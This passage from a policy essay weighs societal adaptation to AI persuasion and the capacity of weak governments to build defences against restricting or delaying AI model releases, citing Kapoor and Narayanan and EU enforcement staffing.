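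Persuasion may not need specialist defenders if people learn to discount what they hear, as the essay *Always Account for Adaptation* argues from the experience of COVID-19. In early 2020 its author expected the disease to run through a passive society, but people changed their behaviour within weeks. They could do the same with AI, by ceasing to trust video from unknown sources or by asking their own chatbot for the other side of an argument. A reader commented that many people don't know how realistic AI-made video has become, so they have no reason to start doubting it. The experiments on political persuasion also lend the objection some support, since more than a third of the effect on people's opinions remained a month later.

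The essay acknowledges that adaptation could fail if a new capability is secret, arrives suddenly and is held by few people. This is a problem for anyone who wants to lengthen the buffer by keeping models private, because bank staff and voters can't get used to a trick they have never seen. A developer that holds a model back should at least describe publicly what the model can do.

### Weak government

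Finally, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the real obstacle to better defences is weak government. Such defences require legislators to find money, agencies to cooperate and thousands of local bodies to act, and the American federal government does this badly. Restricting a few AI companies is tempting because a president can do it alone.

The delays in the table support their diagnosis, since many of the defences existed before anyone had the authority or incentive to use them. But the delays also count against their remedy. A plan that depends on dozens of agencies doing their jobs well is risky in a country where the Environmental Protection Agency could not get states to check the cyber security of their water systems. A second-best measure that one office can carry out might protect more people in the next two years than a better plan that is never implemented.

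That would be a stronger reason for restriction if restrictions were easy to enforce. The EU has the most developed powers over AI developers, and it began enforcing them with 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. Keeping a skill scarce for years would take far more people, because officials would have to track a growing number of models on private computers in many countries. A short delay before release needs the cooperation of only a few companies, so even a weak government could probably arrange one. Hospitals, water companies and banks would still have to use the delay to improve their defences.
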